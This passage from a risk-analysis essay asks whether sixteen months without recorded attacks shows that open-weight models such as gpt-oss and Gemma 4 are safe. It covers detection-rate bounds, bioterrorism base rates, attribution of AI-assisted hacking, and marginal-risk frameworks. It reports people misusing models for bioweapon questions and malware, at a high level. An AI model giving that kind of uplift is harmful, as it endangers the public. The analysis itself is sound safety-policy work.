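highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / (T × d)

*T* is the number of years observed and *d* is the share of events that anyone detects. If events happen at random at a steady rate λ, the chance of detecting none is e^(−λTd). Setting that chance to 5% and solving for λ gives λ ≈ 3/(Td), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Model | Time since release | Share of events detected | Upper bound, events per year |
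|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 16 months | All | 2.2 |
| gpt-oss | 16 months | A quarter | 9 |
| Gemma 4 | 8 months | All | 4.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 8 months | A quarter | 18 |

An upper bound of 2.2 means that if the true rate were above 2.2 attacks a year, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no evidence of an attack for this long. It does not mean that two attacks a year are likely.

That bound is too high to be useful for biological attacks. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites estimates of 0.35 to 3.5 biocrimes or bioterrorist incidents a year worldwide. Only one of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, caused any deaths. *From pandemics to preparedness* counts 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019, or about two every three years. Sixteen months without an attack could not rule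 out that a model had doubled the number of attacks. Lowering the bound to 1% a year, Righetti's estimate for the dangerous case, would take 300 years, even with perfect detection.

The formula also assumes that events are independent, that their rate is steady and that *d* is known. A steady rate is doubtful. The LessWrong post on open weights suggests that a few early incidents with heavy media coverage could inspire imitators, as mass shootings have in the United States. Better tools could also make an old model more useful to attackers. Either would make the next sixteen months riskier than the last sixteen, so a bound calculated from past data may not hold.

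### Few people try, and they need time

The historical counts are low because few people attempt such attacks. Righetti's central figures imply that even if AI crossed the thresholds, somebody capable of making a dangerous virus would try to do so only about once every 20 years. One reader of the LessWrong post mentioned a contest for imaginary terrorist plots run by the security expert Bruce Schneier. Entrants thought of many cheap ways to do great damage, yet terrorists rarely attempt such attacks. The post's author agreed that the small number of would-be bioterrorists reduces the risk substantially.

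A small yearly chance of a pandemic can still mean many deaths on average. The post estimates that open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help with bioweapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly by raising the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1%. Someone who accepts this estimate should expect nearly every year to pass without a catastrophe and still regard the release as very dangerous.

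People who do attempt an attack need time. According to Righetti, an attacker would have to work undetected for months and obtain DNA that some suppliers screen for. Assembling the virus usually takes skills learned in a laboratory, and often several rounds of design and testing. In the eight-week laboratory trial, only about one in twenty novices who had a model's help finished the three core tasks, which were a simplified version of what an attacker would have to do.

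The time needed to prepare an attack shortens the period that counts as evidence. If an attack took a year to prepare, only people who started within four months of gpt-oss's release could have carried one out by December 2026. The bound would then be about 9 a year instead of 2.2, even if investigators detected every attack. Nobody could yet have carried out such an attack using Gemma 4, which has been out for only eight months.

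Hacking takes less time, and many more people do it. So a lack of recorded incidents should be better evidence about cybersecurity, if investigators can usually tell which model a hacker used.

### What a hosted service can see

OpenAI can see how people use ChatGPT. *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into requests from the summer of 2025. Hundreds of users had asked how to make poisons or biological weapons, and OpenAI said that most of the requests concerned poisons. According to the Journal's sources, specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI closed the users' accounts but did not tell the authorities. It said it refers requests to law enforcement when it considers the danger credible.

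OpenAI published gpt-oss that same summer. If some of those users had put the same questions to an uncensored copy on their own computers, no company could have reviewed their conversations or closed their accounts. Nobody knows whether this happened. The ChatGPT cases show that a list of catastrophes leaves out most of what matters for estimating risk, because hundreds of worrying requests led to no known attack. A company that hosts a model can count how many people make such requests and check how good the answers are, but this information is missing for gpt-oss and Gemma.

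The requests dated from the summer of 2025, but the Journal did not report them until July 2026, so anyone searching public sources in the spring of 2026 would have missed them. Incidents involving gpt-oss from the last several months may likewise be missing from the public record.

*Missing data as data* uses burglary to illustrate the general point. If 99% of a city's residents say they have not been burgled, burglary is probably rare. If only 10% answer and none reports a burglary, that is much weaker evidence that burglary is rare. With open-weight models, the users who matter most are the least likely to answer.

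### Which model did the attacker use?

Investigators often cannot tell whether AI was involved in an attack, even after the attack becomes public. In January 2026 the security company Check Point revealed VoidLink, a sophisticated set of hacking tools for Linux systems. Check Point's researchers first thought that a team had spent months building it. Then the developer's security mistakes exposed internal files indicating that one person had used a commercial AI coding tool from ByteDance to produce a working version in under a week. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) reports that nothing in the finished malware had shown the AI's role. It adds that more capable attackers leave fewer traces on the criminal forums where researchers look.

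Identifying the particular model is harder still. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, studied Chinese state-linked groups and could not always identify the model, according to OODA Loop's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*. The security firm Hunt.io could name the tools attackers had used, Claude Code and DeepSeek V4 Pro, because in June 2026 it found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held stolen source code, attack scripts and the operators' logs, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks on government and financial* (2026). ESET could name gpt-oss-20b in PromptLock only because the program called that model.

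For an attack to be recorded under a model's name, somebody has to notice it, recognise that AI played a part, identify the model and publish the finding. If each of these steps happened half the time, about 6% of attacks would appear in the record, and the upper bound for gpt-oss would be about 36 a year instead of 2.2. These probabilities are guesses, but they show that a detection rate of a quarter may be optimistic.

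Suppose that criminals used gpt-oss in 20 attacks a year. If investigators named the model in a quarter of them, the chance of finding no case in sixteen months would be about 0.1%, so finding none would be strong evidence against that many attacks. If they named it in 6%, the chance would be about 19%. The record is therefore decent evidence against frequent misuse that investigators can easily trace, but poor evidence against misuse that is rare or hard to trace. The search also left out threat reports and incident databases, which further lowers the chance that it would have found a case.

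### Attackers had other models to choose from

By the summer of 2026, anyone who wanted an open model for hacking could get a much stronger one than gpt-oss. TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work, according to Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). DeepSeek's models were popular because they perform well and users can customise them. OODA Loop adds that the groups mainly used open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Kimi K3. The hackers whose servers Hunt.io found were using DeepSeek V4 Pro within about a month of CAISI's evaluation of it, though SC Media does not make clear whether they ran their own copy or used DeepSeek's online service.

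Attackers don't always pick the strongest open model. In early 2026, Check Point saw criminals install uncensored versions of WizardLM and OpenHermes, which are older than gpt-oss. Others gave up on running models themselves, which one seller of hacking tools called "more of a burden than something productive". Experienced criminals generally stayed with commercial models despite their restrictions. Popularity matters too. Kimi K2 Thinking was better than gpt-oss at exploiting web applications but started with far fewer downloads.

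This displacement somewhat supports the claim that gpt-oss added little marginal risk. If hackers would have used DeepSeek or a commercial model anyway, withholding gpt-oss would have prevented few attacks. But their use of other models doesn't show what they could have done with gpt-oss, so it can't help us judge whether gpt-oss was below the High threshold.

Displacement weakens the record as evidence of absolute ability, because it shortens the time in which a dangerous gpt-oss would have attracted attackers. If they had reason to choose it only until May 2026, when CAISI published its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the useful record would last nine months, and the upper bound would rise from 2.2 to 4 attacks a year, even with perfect detection. OpenAI's defenders cannot rely fully on both arguments, because the more readily attackers moved to other models, the less their neglect of gpt-oss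 shows about what it can do.

The same argument is weaker for Gemma 4, because few stronger open models run on a home computer. An attacker working privately on a home computer is also unusually hard to detect.

### Small steps and the total risk

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk from gpt-oss was small, and the lack of reported catastrophes since release is consistent with that conclusion. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) supports the general approach. It treats the added risk as minimal when a model only repeats abilities that people can get cheaply and easily elsewhere, and it recommends lighter checks for models well below the frontier, which would fit Google's treatment of Gemma. But it also warns that a comparison made at release does not establish how much harm will follow, and that most evaluations still don't systematically compare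 models with existing tools.

OpenAI set an absolute limit for gpt-oss (High capability) and a relative one (no significant advance over existing open models). In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger thezvi wrote that this seemed the right rule for a company determined to publish weights, provided that different findings would really have stopped the release. Outsiders can't check that condition, because OpenAI has not published the scores that would have counted as High.

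Critics object that a comparison with existing models gets easier to pass with every release. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote that OpenAI's approach was "based on a moving target" and had no external oversight. They noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. They also feared that the dangers might become clear only after a major misuse. If so, we would expect a quiet period before then even if the models were dangerous.

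Suppose that each new open model raises an attacker's chance of success by a tenth compared with the best model already available. Every developer could truthfully call its own step small, but after ten releases the chance would be about 2.6 times as high. The original January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. It proposes that companies or regulators set a stable level of tolerable risk before measuring marginal risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already released.

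*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, refer in some way to competitors' models. The paper considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general, but objects to companies lowering their own safeguards because a rival has weaker ones. It points out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules on the grounds that a competitor had killed more passengers.

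Williams and colleagues also explain why a model can add risk even if it is no more capable than its rivals. Some harms grow with the number of users, so a popular model adds more risk than an obscure one with the same scores. Attackers can also combine models with slightly different strengths. Both points apply to gpt-oss. Many people downloaded it, and it was better than its open rivals at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

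Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI warned that a series of open-weight releases could gradually push the frontier to High or Critical levels without any single clear jump. They said developers should therefore also consider absolute risk. OpenAI's framework partly guards against this, because its 2021 baseline for biology doesn't move when competitors release new models. But the framework binds only OpenAI, which may still relax its safeguards in response to a rival.

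Since then, the total has clearly risen in hacking. gpt-oss failed every simulated network attack that it tried without hints in 2025, and within a year Kimi K3 had completed one. Little of that rise is due to gpt-oss, since it came from newer models made by other companies. But gpt-oss became part of the baseline for later releases. Reflection AI included it among the models it used to argue that Beam added no material risk.

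So the critics are right about the method, and OpenAI is probably right that gpt-oss was a small step in biology. The absence of a catastrophe can't settle the disagreement, because both sides would have expected it. Some people also wouldn't oppose a model's release even if they accepted that it was dangerous. According to the LessWrong post, open models above the biology threshold would probably be worth the lives lost, because outside researchers could use them to study how to keep much more powerful AI under control. A record of incidents couldn't resolve that disagreement, which is about values and later risks.

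### What would have refuted each claim

An experiment that could have counted against a claim is stronger evidence than another year without a catastrophe. After seeing the results of the 2025 laboratory trial, most forecasters in a Forecasting Research Institute survey slightly lowered their predictions of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. A repeat that found a much larger benefit from AI would have raised those predictions. An eight-week trial can therefore change informed opinion in either direction, which sixteen months without a catastrophe cannot do.

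Such a test works best if the developer says beforehand which result would count against its claim. METR (2025) suggested that developers should ideally publish defined thresholds and not revise them for each new model. Because new benchmarks make that difficult, it proposed that companies could instead share updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running any test that uses them. OpenAI did neither for gpt-oss, so the observations below that would refute the companies' claims come from the wording of those claims and the companies' frameworks.

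| Claim | What would have refuted it | Did anyone look? |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss is below High in biology, even after malicious fine-tuning | Novices using gpt-oss succeed at laboratory work that stands in for making a pathogen, while similar novices with 2021 tools fail | No. OpenAI used written tests, and the laboratory trial gave novices hosted models |
| gpt-oss is below High in cybersecurity, even after malicious fine-tuning | A gpt-oss system breaks into a reasonably hardened network from start to finish without human guidance | Partly. OpenAI tried five simulated networks in 2025, and CAISI ran hacking puzzles. Nobody has published a serious attempt with the tools of 2026 |
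| gpt-oss is below High in AI self-improvement | gpt-oss helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Only OpenAI, and without harmful fine-tuning |
| Publishing gpt-oss did not significantly advance open models in biology | gpt-oss clearly beats rival open models that have had the same fine-tuning and tools | Partly. OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model. Reflection AI later found 13 open models, including gpt-oss, fairly close together on a pathogen test |
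| The net new harm from gpt-oss is limited | Investigators find attacks that depended on gpt-oss and that other available models could not have supported | Not systematically. Researchers name a model when the evidence happens to reveal it |
| Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 have a negligible effect on overall risk | Gemma clearly beats the open models already available on a dangerous task | Google published no such comparison |
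| Gemma 4 is below the Critical Capability Levels, as Google's statement about its testing implies | Gemma 4 gives attackers enough help with weapons or hacking to produce additional expected harm at severe scale | Google has published no results. McGrath ran eight simple hacking exercises, and nobody has published a biology test |
| Google had received no reports of malicious use of Gemma by 2025 | One credible report that names Gemma | Google depends on other people to notice and report misuse. SentinelLABS counted servers running Gemma but did not investigate what people used them for |
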